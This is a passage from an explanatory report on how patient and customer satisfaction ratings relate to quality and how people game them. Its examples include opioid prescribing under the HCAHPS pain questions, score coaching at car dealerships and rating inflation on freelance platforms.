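| Eligible patients get a recommended mammogram | 67% | +2.5 points |
| Diabetic patients get a recommended eye exam | 52% | +0.8 points |
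| Patients have a hospital admission that good primary care might prevent | 4% | −0.36 points |

These are differences between the best and worst possible ratings, so the difference between a four-star and a five-star doctor is only about a quarter as large. *Finding the Right Doctor*, Stone's press release about the published version of Chen and Lee's study, quotes Chen as saying that reviews are "highly correlated" with clinical quality. The earlier paper describes the correlations as small but positive, which fits these figures better. Doctors with higher ratings do tend to have better clinical quality here, but ratings are weak evidence of a doctor's clinical ability.

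Differences between patients may also explain some of the relationship. People who look after their health may be more likely to get a mammogram and to choose a pleasant doctor. Chen adjusted for patients' age, sex, race, location and previous health, but this can't remove every difference. The link with board exams is harder to explain this way.

The results for mammograms, eye exams and admissions come from primary care and may not apply to surgeons. Patients can notice whether a family doctor arranges a mammogram, but they are unconscious during the most important part of an operation. Surgeons' ratings could therefore reflect how well they explain a procedure but not how well they perform it.

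### How much a star is worth to a doctor

Doctors with better ratings may attract more patients for reasons other than the ratings, such as a newly renovated office. To isolate the effect of ratings, Chen used the fact that some reviewers are more generous than others. Suppose two equally good doctors each have one review. One reviewer gives other businesses, mostly restaurants, an average of 4.5 stars, and the other gives them 3.5. The doctor who happens to get the more generous reviewer can expect a rating 0.57 stars higher.

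Chen compared doctors who had generous reviewers with doctors who had harsh ones and found that an extra star raises a doctor's annual Medicare revenue by 1.9% and number of Medicare patients by 1.2%. Revenue and patient numbers had followed similar trends in the two groups before their first reviews, which supports the comparison.

The effect is only 1% or 2% because most patients never look at Yelp. About 39% of a doctor's patients each year are new. Chen calculates that if a tenth of those check Yelp, an extra star would have to raise the number of them who choose the doctor by about 38% to produce that effect. So the people who read reviews seem to take them seriously, and the reward for a high rating could grow if more patients read them.

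### What doctors did after their first review

Chen then tested whether doctors ordered more of what patients might want once they had a rating to protect. Chen compared doctors who got their first review by 2015 with doctors who got theirs in 2016 or 2017, using records up to 2015, when the second group still had no reviews. The comparison included only patients who were already seeing the doctor before the first review, since new patients attracted by a rating might want different care.

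After a first review, spending on laboratory tests and scans rose by about $2 per doctor visit, or 1.1%. Total outpatient spending rose by about $9, or 1.0%. Opioid prescriptions, emergency visits and two scores for patients' general health didn't change significantly.

If the extra spending comes entirely from more tests, a doctor who used to order 100 tests a month now orders about one more. The extra tests didn't measurably improve health, so some were probably wasteful. Chen calls the evidence only suggestive, because doctors don't receive their first review at random. A doctor who has just bought new equipment, for example, might order more tests and attract more attention online.

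The doctors in this study had only 5.3 reviews each on average, so a single review can noticeably change a doctor's rating. If a doctor has five reviews and one of them changes from one star to five, the average rises by 0.8 stars. That would raise Medicare revenue by about 1.5%, or $1,500 a year for a doctor who earns $100,000 a year from Medicare. But if only one patient in 500 writes a review, agreeing to a particular patient's request for a scan is worth about $3 a year on average. Doctors may not calculate like this, and one angry review can upset them far more than the lost income would justify. Still, the reward for pleasing any one patient is much weaker than at a video service that asks every patient for a rating when the call ends.

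### Safe or too small to matter

Justin Dimick, senior author of the 2017 hospital study, told Thomas that Medicare's incentives were probably too small and its measures too complex. The worked example supports this, as does the delay of about two years between treating a patient and receiving the money. The doctors and nurses who treat the patient also don't receive the reward themselves. But Norton found evidence that hospitals respond to small rewards, so the size of the incentives may not be the whole explanation.

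Payment didn't noticeably raise patient-experience scores. This limits what the hospital studies can show about Goodhart's law, because hospitals that don't respond to a reward have no reason to neglect anything else. Finding no harm to other care would be reassuring about similar payment schemes, but it wouldn't show that a payment that did change hospitals' behavior would be safe.

The hospital results are therefore reassuring about tying modest payments to ratings for whole organisations that are also judged on deaths and infections. They don't justify tying a large part of an individual doctor's pay to ratings alone. The Yelp study is a slight reason for caution, because tests increased even though the incentive was weak, but the increase was small and may have had another cause.

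To learn more from Medicare's programme, researchers could repeat the ambulance study with HCAHPS scores from after October 2012 and see whether patients assigned by chance to better-rated hospitals are still more likely to survive.

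## Pain questions and opioid prescribing

The most heated argument about paying hospitals for patient experience concerned opioids, strong and addictive painkillers such as oxycodone. The HCAHPS survey used to include questions about pain. Many doctors believed the questions pushed them to overprescribe opioids as addiction and overdoses were rising. CMS eventually dropped the questions, although it had found no evidence that they led to overprescribing.

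### The questions and their removal

American hospitals had reasons to take pain more seriously before the survey existed. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, introduced standards for managing pain. According to *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*, these standards led hospitals to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" alongside measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate. The standards were a response to many patients' pain going untreated, but they also reflected a mistaken view of how addictive opioids were.

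HCAHPS began in 2006 with three questions about pain. *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse* (Tefera and Lehrman, 2016), a presentation for hospitals by two CMS officials, gives the wording. The first question asked whether the patient had needed medicine for pain, and 73% said yes. Those patients then rated, from "never" to "always", how often their pain was under control and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. None of the questions mentioned opioids.

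CMS published hospitals' pain scores from 2008 and began counting them towards payment in October 2012. The amount of money was small. Pain was one of eight equally weighted aspects of patient experience, which made up a quarter of a hospital's total score in fiscal 2016. The programme put 1.75% of basic payments at stake that year, so the share that depended on pain was:

1/8 × 25% × 1.75% = 0.055%

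For a hospital with $40 million a year in basic Medicare payments, this is about $22,000.

In 2013 the American Medical Association called on CMS to suspend the use of the pain scores, and the campaign peaked in 2016. That April, according to BioCentury's *Group asks CMS to remove pain questions from hospital survey* (2016), Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing asked CMS to remove the questions, arguing that they had encouraged "aggressive opioid use". Two weeks later the American Hospital Association asked CMS only to suspend the scores' use in payment while it redesigned the questions. Hospitals would still ask patients about pain and publish the scores (AHA, 2016).

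In July 2016, CMS proposed to stop using scores on the pain questions to set hospital payments. A doctor writing on KevinMD (2016), who had campaigned for four years, called the announcement a big victory. CMS finalized the change on 1 November 2016, with the support of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (*CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey*, 2016). CMS (2016) wrote in its press release that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect" on prescribing, but that it wanted to remove any financial pressure doctors might feel. The change applied to payments from fiscal 2018, and CMS continued to publish the scores.

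In January 2018 CMS replaced the pain questions. The new ones asked whether patients had had any pain, and how often staff talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it. A nurse could earn an "always" by explaining why an opioid was a bad idea, so the new questions gave staff less reason to offer one. They also distinguished between hospitals more reliably. With 300 completed surveys per hospital, CMS estimated the reliability of the new measure at 0.87 (1 would be perfect), compared with between 0.7 and 0.8 for the old one. The U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' group, opposed the change.

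Within months CMS proposed dropping the new questions too, because some in the field feared they could still create pressure to prescribe opioids. FierceHealthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* reports that CMS planned to remove them in 2022 and asked researchers for any evidence that such surveys affect prescribing. Before then, Congress passed a law to address the opioid crisis that barred CMS from publishing answers to the new questions from surveys in 2018 or 2019, according to HFMA's *HCAHPS Changes Coming in Opioid Bill* (2018). CMS's *HCAHPS Update Training* (2019) explains that the questions were dropped for patients discharged from 1 October 2019 onward. The replacement questions therefore never affected a hospital's payment or its public scores.

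### What doctors reported

The most quoted evidence that ratings led to opioid prescriptions comes from a survey by the medical society of one US state, analysed in *Impact of patient satisfaction ratings on physicians and clinical care* (Zgierska, Rabago and Miller, 2014). The table shows how many of the 131 doctors who answered these questions had ever done each of the following because of patient satisfaction surveys.

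| Action | Share of doctors |
|---|---|
| Ordered a test they felt was inappropriate | 55.0% |
| Prescribed an antibiotic they felt was inappropriate | 51.1% |
| Prescribed an opioid they felt was inappropriate | 48.1% |
| Admitted a patient to hospital | 33.6% |
| Performed a procedure they felt was unnecessary | 17.6% |
| Operated when they felt it was unnecessary | 0% |

Of the doctors asked how often satisfaction scores led them to give inappropriate care, 14% answered "often" and 34% answered "sometimes". One doctor wrote about giving "a few pain pills" to drug seekers whom the doctor would once have refused.

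Time's *The Obamacare Quirk That Is Fueling the Opioid Epidemic* cited the 48% figure during the 2016 campaign. But only 3.9% of the society's roughly 4,000 members replied, and the society had written the survey after members complained about ratings. The 63 doctors who reported an inappropriate opioid prescription are 1.6% of the membership. Zgierska and colleagues also say some respondents may have been poor doctors with a grievance about their bad ratings. The survey is good evidence that some doctors prescribe opioids for the sake of their ratings, but it can't show how many do.

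The survey is also weak evidence against the HCAHPS pain questions in particular. Doctors answered it between March and July 2012, before HCAHPS scores affected payment, though hospitals knew this was coming. More than half of the doctors worked in emergency departments, but HCAHPS covers only patients who stay overnight. Much of the pressure they described probably came from their own employers. Of the doctors who answered, 59% said that part of their pay depended on patient satisfaction, and 20% said that someone had threatened their job because of it.

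CMS never intended hospitals to use HCAHPS to judge individual doctors or nurses. Tefera and Lehrman explain that the survey doesn't identify them and usually produces too few answers about any one of them for a fair comparison. But a hospital can match the answers to its own records, or add its own questions, and CMS can't stop it. In KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers*, Steve Diaz says it is not unusual for hospitals to base some of a doctor's pay on ratings. In *The effect of patient satisfaction scores on physician job satisfaction and burnout*, a survey of 107 doctors who treat spine pain, 23 said the scores affected their pay and 54 felt pressure to emphasise them.

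This weakens CMS's argument that the money was too small to matter. A reward of 0.055% is tiny for a hospital, but a hospital that wants it, or wants to look good in public, can put much stronger pressure on its staff. Doctors may also overestimate how much money is at stake. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, one hospital doctor told interviewers, in effect, that a hospital doesn't get paid unless patients' pain is well controlled. This is false, but a doctor who believes it has a strong reason to prescribe opioids.

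For *The Association of Patient Satisfaction-Based Incentives with Primary Care Physician Opioid Prescribing* (2018), Carrico, Mahoney and colleagues emailed a survey to all 1,404 members of Colorado's academy of family physicians, and 146 replied. Among the 39 doctors whose practices rewarded them financially for satisfaction scores, 36% said that patient satisfaction surveys had at least a slight impact on their opioid prescribing, compared with 12% of the 66 whose practices ran such surveys without rewards.

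Only 10.4% of the doctors surveyed replied, and they may not be typical. But if the true share who felt an impact were 12% in both groups, rewarded doctors who felt one would have to be about four times as likely to reply as rewarded doctors who didn't to explain the whole difference. That is possible, since reward schemes annoy many doctors. A more basic problem is that the survey didn't ask whether the impact was to prescribe more or fewer opioids. Some doctors may have meant fewer, although it seems likelier that they meant more.

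### Whether fewer opioids mean lower ratings

Doctors' reports would be easier to believe if prescribing fewer opioids clearly lowered ratings. The most striking example is the emergency department at Marion General Hospital in Indiana, which halved its opioid prescribing rate over 18 months. FierceHealthcare's *Pain management in ER may significantly impact patient satisfaction* reports that the department then fell from the 58th percentile to the 14th among 1,100 emergency departments using the same survey. If scores across these departments follow a bell curve, it fell by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is large compared with the ordinary differences between departments.

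The new policy is a plausible cause. The department's medical director described patients shouting, spitting and swinging at him when he refused them painkillers. But this is a single hospital that attracted a journalist's attention, and journalists are less likely to cover hospitals that cut opioids without incident. The department may also have changed in other ways, such as longer waits. The case is also evidence about patients rather than about how doctors respond to ratings, because Marion General cut its prescribing despite the risk to its scores.

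Berkovich and Leff (2019), in *Physician Characteristics and Treatment Modalities in Relation to Patient Satisfaction Scores*, found a similar relationship among 115 primary care doctors near Philadelphia. Doctors who prescribed opioids to more of their patients with back pain had a larger share of patients who rated them 9 or 10. They found no significant relationship for lower back scans or for antibiotics for respiratory illness.

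The ratings were anonymous, so Berkovich and Leff couldn't tell whether the patients who received opioids were the ones who gave high ratings. Patients who need regular opioid prescriptions may also stay with a doctor who renews those prescriptions, which would give that doctor both more opioid prescriptions and more satisfied patients. The same highly rated doctors also did better on preventive care, with more patients up to date with mammograms and colonoscopies.

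Studies of surgery suggest otherwise. Lee and colleagues (2017) compared 47 Michigan hospitals using records of more than 31,000 surgical patients, according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores*. They ranked the hospitals by the average amount of opioids patients collected from pharmacies in the 30 days after discharge. AJMC reports that this average was below 356 milligrams of morphine or the equivalent (about 47 standard oxycodone tablets) in the lowest fifth of hospitals and above 465 milligrams (about 62 tablets) in the highest. The share of patients who said their pain was always well controlled was nearly the same, at 69.5% in the lowest fifth and 69.1% in the highest.

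This is good evidence that surgeons could send patients home with fewer tablets without hurting their hospital's pain score. It is weaker evidence about treatment on the ward, because the HCAHPS questions covered pain during the stay, whereas Lee and colleagues measured drugs collected afterwards. All the patients also had the same private insurer. And as with satisfaction and death rates, a comparison between hospitals can miss patterns among patients within a hospital.

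Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, studied a New York hospital group that in October 2018 limited the opioids its surgeons prescribed after keyhole hip surgery. The average prescription fell by 56.5%, from about 33 tablets to 14 or 15. Patients' average rating of their pain control hardly changed, going from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5.

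However, only 25 of the 113 patients had their surgery after the change. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that ratings could have fallen by as much as 0.24 points without the study detecting it. That is more than the difference in ratings between visits with an antibiotic and visits with no prescription at Included Health, the video service. But Bloom and colleagues list other studies with similar results, including their own on shoulder replacement and one on hip and knee replacement. Several small studies that agree are more convincing than one, although hospitals whose ratings fell may be less willing to publish.

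### Unused tablets and refused requests

These results may be compatible with Marion General's experience, because a patient who comes to an emergency department expecting an opioid certainly notices leaving without one, whereas a surgical patient may not notice getting fewer spare pills. AJMC cites a study in which surgical patients took 28% of the opioid pills prescribed to them. A patient who would have taken nine tablets is in no more pain if they go home with 15 instead of 33. The surgical patients in New York also received two weeks of another type of painkiller.

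Marion General's experience is therefore probably closer to the refused referrals and medicines in Jerant's study than to surgery. This means hospitals can get rid of a good deal of overprescribing, without lowering their ratings, by handing out fewer spare tablets. The prescriptions most likely to raise a rating are the ones patients ask for, including those requested by people who are already addicted.

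Emergency departments should be the best place to test this, but the evidence there is hard to interpret. Research from 2014, which KFF Health News mentions, found no link between receiving painkillers, including opioids, and patients' ratings. But in a survey that Bloom and colleagues cite, half of emergency doctors believed that opioids made patients more satisfied.

The patients who receive opioids tend to be those in the most pain, and pain lowers ratings. *How do clinical and operational characteristics impact ED patient experience scores?* (Torres, 2025) summarises a study by Kuhn and colleagues of 58,622 emergency visits, in which patients who arrived in pain were less satisfied. Suppose that severe pain lowers a rating by half a point and an opioid raises it by half a point. Patients in severe pain who got an opioid would then give the same ratings as patients with mild pain who didn't,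 and a researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that opioids make no difference to ratings. Adjusting for pain severity helps only if the hospital recorded it accurately.

### Payment and prescribing

Most of this research is about whether opioids raise ratings. CMS's decision depended on whether paying hospitals for ratings raises opioid prescribing, and there is much less evidence on that question. The closest study is Liu, Gauri and Jindal (2021), *The role of patient satisfaction in hospitals' medicare reimbursements*, which compared matched hospitals and found that pain management was the only patient-experience score that improved under the payment incentives.

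Critics of the questions would have predicted this, since writing a prescription is a quicker way to raise a score than improving communication or making a ward quieter. But hospitals could also have raised their pain scores honestly, for example by having nurses check on patients more often or by using other painkillers. The improvement could also be due to luck. If payment had no effect on any of the eight scores, there would still be up to an 18% chance that at least one would show a statistically significant improvement. A higher pain score isn't necessarily a bad result either, since relieving pain is part of good care.

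Opioid prescribing in the United States had been rising since the 1990s, and the amount prescribed per person peaked around 2010, before pain scores affected anyone's payment. So the pain questions can't have started the epidemic, and tying payment to the scores can't have driven most of it. The questions could still have kept prescribing higher than it would otherwise have been.

Prescribing kept falling after CMS removed the questions from the payment formula, but this isn't evidence that the removal worked, because other efforts to limit opioids began around the same time. In 2016 the CDC published guidelines on opioids for chronic pain, and New York limited first prescriptions for acute pain to a seven-day supply. Medicare introduced its own restrictions in 2017. Studies of individual hospitals also have to account for the national decline. *Assessment of Opioid Prescribing Practices*,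 a study of one health system's effort to prescribe less, included the six months before the effort began because national prescribing was already falling.

A difference-in-differences study could separate the effect of the pain questions' removal from the trend in opioid prescribing by comparing hospitals in the payment programme with the small rural hospitals outside it. Researchers could also compare hospitals that had a lot to gain from a better pain score with those that had nothing to gain, as Norton's team did for other measures.

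Such a study would have trouble choosing a starting date, because the incentive ended some months before hospitals knew it had. Because payment came two years later, the removal of the pain questions for fiscal 2018 applied to patients treated in 2016. For most of that year, until CMS announced the change, hospitals still thought those patients' answers about pain would count.

The economists Dhaval Dave and Kosali Simon have led a project on hospital payment and opioids at the NBER, an American research organisation, but its page lists no results. CMS was accurate in saying that it had no evidence of an effect, but this is not very reassuring without a comparison of this kind. AJMC notes that little research existed when CMS made its decision.

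Even a good study of the removal might find little effect, because most of the incentive remained. CMS kept publishing pain scores, and the overall rating from 0 to 10 still counted towards payment. In CMS's trial, the two old questions about pain control and help from staff predicted the overall rating better than any of the new pain questions. Hospitals that wanted more ratings of 9 or 10 therefore still had a reason to keep patients free of pain, including by prescribing opioids.

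Taking pain out of the formula was still a sensible precaution, because some doctors clearly felt pressure, very little money was involved, and CMS kept the information. Deleting the questions about communication is harder to justify. They didn't affect payment, a hospital could do well on them without prescribing anything, and according to a CMS fact sheet (2016), the survey was the only source of nationally comparable data on how hospitals manage pain. Neither step stopped a hospital from using its own survey to set its emergency doctors' pay.

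## Score coaching and selective surveying in business

In business, employees can often raise a rating without changing the service, whereas a doctor who prescribes a drug to please a patient changes the care. One way to raise the rating is score coaching, which means telling or pressing customers to give a high score. Another is selective solicitation, which means steering surveys towards satisfied customers and away from dissatisfied ones.

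### The methods

Pleading with customers is the most familiar method. In a Bain article on incentive pay, the consultant Rob Markey describes buying a car from a salesman who circled two questions on a copy of the survey. The salesman said he could lose his bonus and his access to the best cars if Markey scored either question below 10. Markey was happy with the purchase and wanted to give tens anyway, but he trusted the salesman less afterwards.

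*The simple metric that's taking over big business* (Colvin, 2020) describes subtler pressure. Some managers send surveys that show 9 and 10 in green, 7 and 8 in yellow and lower scores in red. Others enter every respondent in a prize draw, since people doubt they can win after giving a low score.

Some employees offer customers bribes. In the Los Angeles Times' *Customer surveys have taken over the world*, a business professor recalls a car salesperson who offered free floor mats in return for a good rating. Colvin reports that some customers propose the trade themselves, offering a 10 in exchange for another $500 off the price.

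Dealers can usually see who gave which score, so they can threaten customers or retaliate against them. Consumerist's *Car Dealerships Still Don’t Understand How Customer Surveys Should Work* describes a Toyota buyer whose salesperson phoned to scold her after she gave a bad score. The call came too late to change that survey, but it may make her less willing to answer the next one honestly.

An employee can also answer the survey in the customer's place. Colvin describes a telecoms company that texted customers a survey at the end of each shop visit. Some employees replaced a customer's phone number with their own, gave themselves a 10 and then changed the number back.

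*Subaru Says Calif. Dealership Forged Customer Surveys* (Coe, 2015) describes a lawsuit in which Subaru made a similar accusation against a California dealership. According to an article on DealerELITE, a website for car dealers, the complaint alleges that 12 employees supplied false email addresses for customers so that the surveys came to them, and filled in 224 surveys in 2014. The dealership had left a remediation programme for low scores only the year before. Jalopnik's *Subaru Claims Dealership Falsified Customer Surveys To Avoid Termination* quotes Subaru's complaint that it "will likely never know" how satisfied the customers were. These are one side's allegations, but they show how such a scheme could work.

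Removing unhappy customers from the survey list takes less effort. In WardsAuto's *Dealers Unhappy With Satisfaction Surveys*, a dealership executive says that staff at some dealerships deliberately write down the wrong address for a buyer they know is unhappy. Call-centre employees who have to invite customers to take a survey can skip the angry ones. Companies sometimes exclude unhappy customers without meaning to cheat. One car insurer surveyed only customers whose claims it had paid, because payment marked the end of the process, so it never heard from those whose claims it had rejected.

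A dealership can even refuse the sale. A former sales manager told Jones that it was sometimes necessary to turn away a very unhappy customer, because it could take 15 perfect surveys to make up for one bad one. If the bad survey scores 20%, 15 perfect ones bring the average up to a target of 95%. Unlike most of these methods, refusing a sale clearly affects the customer, who has to buy the car somewhere else.

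A company can also time its surveys to reach people who have just ordered a new product and avoid those it is chasing for a late payment. Ensing, in *Let me help you with that*, lists a rise in responses towards the end of a scoring period as a possible sign of manipulation. Ensing was a research director at Maritz Research, which runs surveys for carmakers.

### Why car dealerships are prone to it

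A car salesperson can spend hours with a buyer before the survey arrives, and each salesperson gets so few surveys that a single answer can matter. The dealership also often supplies the buyer's contact details. Medicare's hospital survey, by contrast, goes to a random sample of patients after they have left.

The bonuses make this worse. Consumerist reports that one salesperson lost $100 of a $150 commission if a customer rated the dealership's snacks only 8 out of 10. Suppose any score below 10 has the same effect, and the salesperson sells ten cars in a month. If four of the buyers give an 8 for something, the salesperson earns $1,100 instead of $1,500. Persuading two of those four to answer 10 would add $200, more than the full commission on another car.

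If the payment instead rose evenly with the score, from $0 for a zero to $100 for a 10, an 8 would cost the salesperson only $20, and persuading the same two customers would earn $40. Like the Net Promoter Score, the actual scheme gives the salesperson no reason to help the angriest customers.

Dealership owners have much more at stake. According to Automotive News, General Motors dealers who get high survey scores and meet their sales targets can receive six-figure cash incentives every quarter. Competition may spread the cheating. *CSI is a waste of time*, a column in Canadian Auto Dealer, argues that dishonest dealers raise the standard that honest ones have to match, so more dealers start offering free oil changes for good surveys. This is an opinion, but it follows naturally if carmakers compare dealers with each other.

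### How many buyers notice

The most detailed figures come from TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007). TrueDelta, a website that collects owners' reports on car reliability, invited about 7,000 of its panel members in the United States and Canada and received 1,728 responses about new cars from the 2003 model year or later. The table shows what buyers remembered the salesperson or manager saying about the carmaker's survey. Buyers could choose more than one answer.

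| What the salesperson or manager said | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Never mentioned a survey | 25% |
| Only mentioned that one would come | 30% |
| Asked to fix any problems instead of having the buyer report them | 36% |
| Asked for perfect scores without begging | 28% |
| Said a bonus depended on perfect scores | 9% |
| Begged for perfect scores | 8% |
| Asked the buyer to fill in the survey at the dealership while staff watched | 2% |
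| Asked the buyer to bring in the blank survey for staff to fill in | 2% |
| Offered a gift for cooperating | 2% |

About 45% of buyers reported some attempt to influence their answers. Of those who completed the carmaker's survey, 12% said they had given higher scores as a result, and just over 3% said they had given lower ones. Perfect scores made up 36% of the surveys, so pressure might have produced up to a third of these if everyone who raised their scores raised them to perfect, though some probably only went from poor to good. But TrueDelta suspects that people underreport influence because they don't like to admit it, even to themselves.

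The sample wasn't random. People who had bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, and some were recalling a purchase from several years earlier. Only 7% of respondents were women, of whom 37% felt pressured, compared with 27% of men, so a sample with more women might have reported slightly more pressure.

Asking for perfect scores doesn't guarantee them. Half of Nissan buyers said the salesperson had asked or begged for perfect scores, but only 23% gave them. Among BMW buyers, 63% reported such requests and 67% gave perfect scores. The samples were small (70 responses for Nissan and 46 for BMW), and salespeople may ask more often at dealerships where customers are less happy to begin with, so comparing brands can't show how well asking works.

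The survey industry objects to counting every request as manipulation. Ensing points out that the most common request, for a chance to fix problems before the customer reports them, can be good customer service, and TrueDelta makes the same point. If a dealer cleans a stained seat to avoid a bad score, the survey has done some good. But the dealer is also asking the buyer not to tell the carmaker about the stain. If most buyers agree, the carmaker won't find out that the dealership keeps delivering dirty cars.

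Other surveys found much less coaching. J.D. Power's *Dealer Coaching of Customers is Not Widespread or Effective* (2004) covers more than 97,000 new-car buyers, who rated dealers' service departments. Only 6% reported that anyone had tried to influence how they filled in a satisfaction survey. Of that 6%, 60% said the attempt made no difference to their satisfaction, according to F&I and Showroom (2004), a trade magazine.

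Coached customers were also much less satisfied, which J.D. Power took as evidence that coaching is ineffective. Coaching may irritate people, but staff may also plead most when they know a repair has gone badly. And customers who complained to J.D. Power might still have given the carmaker the tens the dealer wanted. The setting probably explains part of the gap between 6% and 45%, since salespeople have more time with a buyer than service staff do, and often have more of their own pay at stake.

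The lowest estimate comes from MaritzCX, which runs surveys for several large carmakers. Chris Travell, one of its vice presidents, called it a myth that salespeople heavily influence scores. He said that only 3% of consumers in a study for an unnamed carmaker reported that a salesperson had influenced their answers. This is weak evidence, because the DealerELITE article gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, and MaritzCX has an interest in defending its surveys. All these figures also leave out anything customers can't see, since a buyer whose survey went to a false address would tell a pollster that no survey came.

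### Enterprise and a call centre

Enterprise, the car-rental company that provided the model for the Net Promoter system, bases promotions partly on a branch's satisfaction score. According to Bain, the company heard rumours that employees at a few branches were changing unhappy customers' phone numbers so that survey callers could not reach them. Enterprise calls this "speeding" and can dismiss employees for it.

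Ensing cites Enterprise as a company where manipulation is not rampant, because managers make clear that they won't tolerate it. Both accounts may be right, since a few branches could manipulate scores even if most of the company is honest. But Enterprise has its own name for the practice, which suggests that it has come up more than once.

Altering a few records can have a large effect. Suppose 100 of a branch's customers would answer the Net Promoter question: 60 promoters, 20 passives and 20 detractors. Its score is 40. If employees make ten of the detractors unreachable, 60 of the remaining 90 customers are promoters and ten are detractors, and the score rises to about 56. To gain as much by winning over passives, with all 100 customers still in the survey, the branch would have to turn 16 of the 20 into promoters.

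Call-centre employees can influence a customer's mood just before the survey. Adriana Bourgeois told the Los Angeles Times that she earned $10 an hour at Teleperformance in Louisiana, mostly answering billing calls for the phone company AT&T. Customers who were angry with AT&T could only show it by giving the employee a bad rating. Every caller got a routine rebate, but Bourgeois said employees learned to present it as a special favour, which made customers feel better treated.

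This is one former employee's account, and Teleperformance did not respond to the newspaper. As with Enterprise, one case can't show how common the practice is. Newspapers prefer outrageous stories, which makes gaming look more common than it is, but the difficulty of detecting successful gaming has the opposite effect. General Motors once adjusted dealers' scores because of interference with online surveys. It told Automotive News that the problem "was not widespread", but wouldn't say how many dealerships were involved.

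Bain promotes the Net Promoter Score and is also one of the main sources on how people abuse it. The consultants Markey and Reichheld write in *Net Promoter®, Pay and Predictable (but Unintended) Consequences* that almost every company that ties pay to the score early on finds employees coaching customers, sometimes at their bosses' suggestion. Scores then rise, but they call the improvement "wholly illusory". Reichheld, who created the score, writes in Bain's *The Dubious Argument Against NPS* that frontline employees' pay should almost never depend on customer feedback scores.

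People rarely criticise the use of their own product so harshly, which makes these critics more believable about whether gaming happens. They have also seen many companies from the inside, since Bain had handled nearly 750 Net Promoter projects in the decade to 2020. But they don't say how many companies they counted, and companies with problems may be more likely to call in consultants. Blaming bad incentives also protects the score from criticism and gives companies a reason to pay for advice on using it properly.

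A dealership that pushes hard for survey responses can still learn from them. Darrell Waltrip Honda in Tennessee is known locally for its persistent calls, and one customer told the Los Angeles Times that it coaches people to give fives. Its general manager learned from the surveys that service customers disliked the shuttle van. The dealership began paying for Uber rides instead, and he says satisfaction rose. Customers who give a perfect overall score may still mention a specific problem.

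### Rating inflation on platforms

Ratings can also rise without any coaching, because customers don't want to hurt the person they are rating. One buyer in TrueDelta's survey gave good scores mostly out of pity. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) examines how this affects ratings over time in a large online marketplace for freelance work such as programming and design. The share of freelancers who received five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. An employer who insisted on five stars would have ruled out two-thirds of freelancers at the start of that period but only 15% at the end.

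The freelancers might have improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The predicted ratings also rose, but much less than the actual ones. More than half of the increase came from employers lowering their standards. If employers' comments have become kinder too, the true share is larger.

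The platform then began asking employers for a second rating, which it kept private. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the same person again, 28.4% publicly gave that person four stars or more. Almost nobody gave a good private rating and a bad public one. Some employers told the platform that they feared retaliation, and others said they didn't want to harm the freelancer.

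After ten months, the platform started showing averages of the private ratings to future employers. Those ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. This is some of the best evidence for Goodhart's law in any field where people have studied ratings, because the question stayed the same while its consequences changed. There was no second platform for comparison, but the comments make it unlikely that freelancers had suddenly become much better. The ratings inflated even though the averages didn't reveal which employer had given which rating.

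The process can reinforce itself, because as low ratings become rare, four stars starts to look bad and does more damage, which makes employers more reluctant to give it. Ride-hailing has a similar problem. Filippas and colleagues cite a finding that riders gave five stars on nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017. Quartz reports that Uber planned to make riders explain any rating below five stars. This could give Uber useful information, but it also makes it more work for riders to give an honest four stars than to give five out of politeness.

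Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) report in *Reputation Inflation* that average ratings rose in five online marketplaces, but they had enough data to separate inflation from real improvement in only one.

### Whether the Net Promoter Score predicts growth

These practices would matter little to investors if companies with higher scores still grew faster. In 2003 Reichheld called the Net Promoter Score the one number a company needs to grow, but he had compared scores from 2001 and 2002 with sales growth between 1999 and 2002. Much of that growth came before the scores were collected, so customers may have been more willing to recommend companies that were already doing well.

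Keiningham and colleagues tested the claim in 2007 with data from five industries and found that the Net Promoter Score did not predict growth. But they had at most four companies in each industry, and in a single comparison of four companies, a correlation has to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant. They also found no significant relationship between growth and the other customer measures they tested, such as satisfaction, although other research has found one. Their study therefore doesn't support the idea that the score is better than other measures, but it doesn't show that the score is useless.

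Later research is more favorable to the Net Promoter Score. *Taking the measure of net promoter score* (Jaramillo, Deitz and colleagues, 2024) found that both the score and customer satisfaction predicted differences in companies' financial performance, with satisfaction doing slightly better. So Reichheld's question seems to be a reasonable measure of what customers think, but not a uniquely good one.

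Reichheld told Colvin that a company can raise its score by 30 to 40 points by sending the request under its own name. *Why Net Promoter Score is past its prime* (strategy+business, 2019) describes a Wall Street Journal report that chief executives routinely cite the score to investors and that it never declines. Companies may be gaming the score, or executives may stop mentioning it when it falls.

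## Changes made to repair satisfaction measures, and what they achieved

Hospitals, universities and companies have tried several ways to make ratings more informative or less harmful. Some have reworded the questions or changed how they collect answers. Others have reduced how much depends on the score or added a second measure. The US government has also banned some ways of manipulating reviews. Researchers have measured how several of these changes affect ratings, but rarely how they affect the service itself.

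### Different questions

HCAHPS already consisted mostly of experience questions when CMS revised it for patients discharged from January 2025. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Program Updates* (2024), the agency added eight questions and dropped five after reviewing research and interviewing patients. Patients used to report how often they got help as soon as they "wanted" it after pressing the call button, and they now report how often they got it as soon as they "needed" it after asking for help right away. A patient who had to wait for an extra pillow while the nurse dealt with an emergency may find it easier to answer "always" to the new version.

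Other new questions cover how often staff were up to date about the patient's care and how often they worked well together. Patients can observe both, and staff would struggle to seem up to date without reading the notes. The new questions about rest are easier to exploit. A hospital could improve its score by skipping overnight checks, which is good for patients who don't need them but dangerous for those who do.

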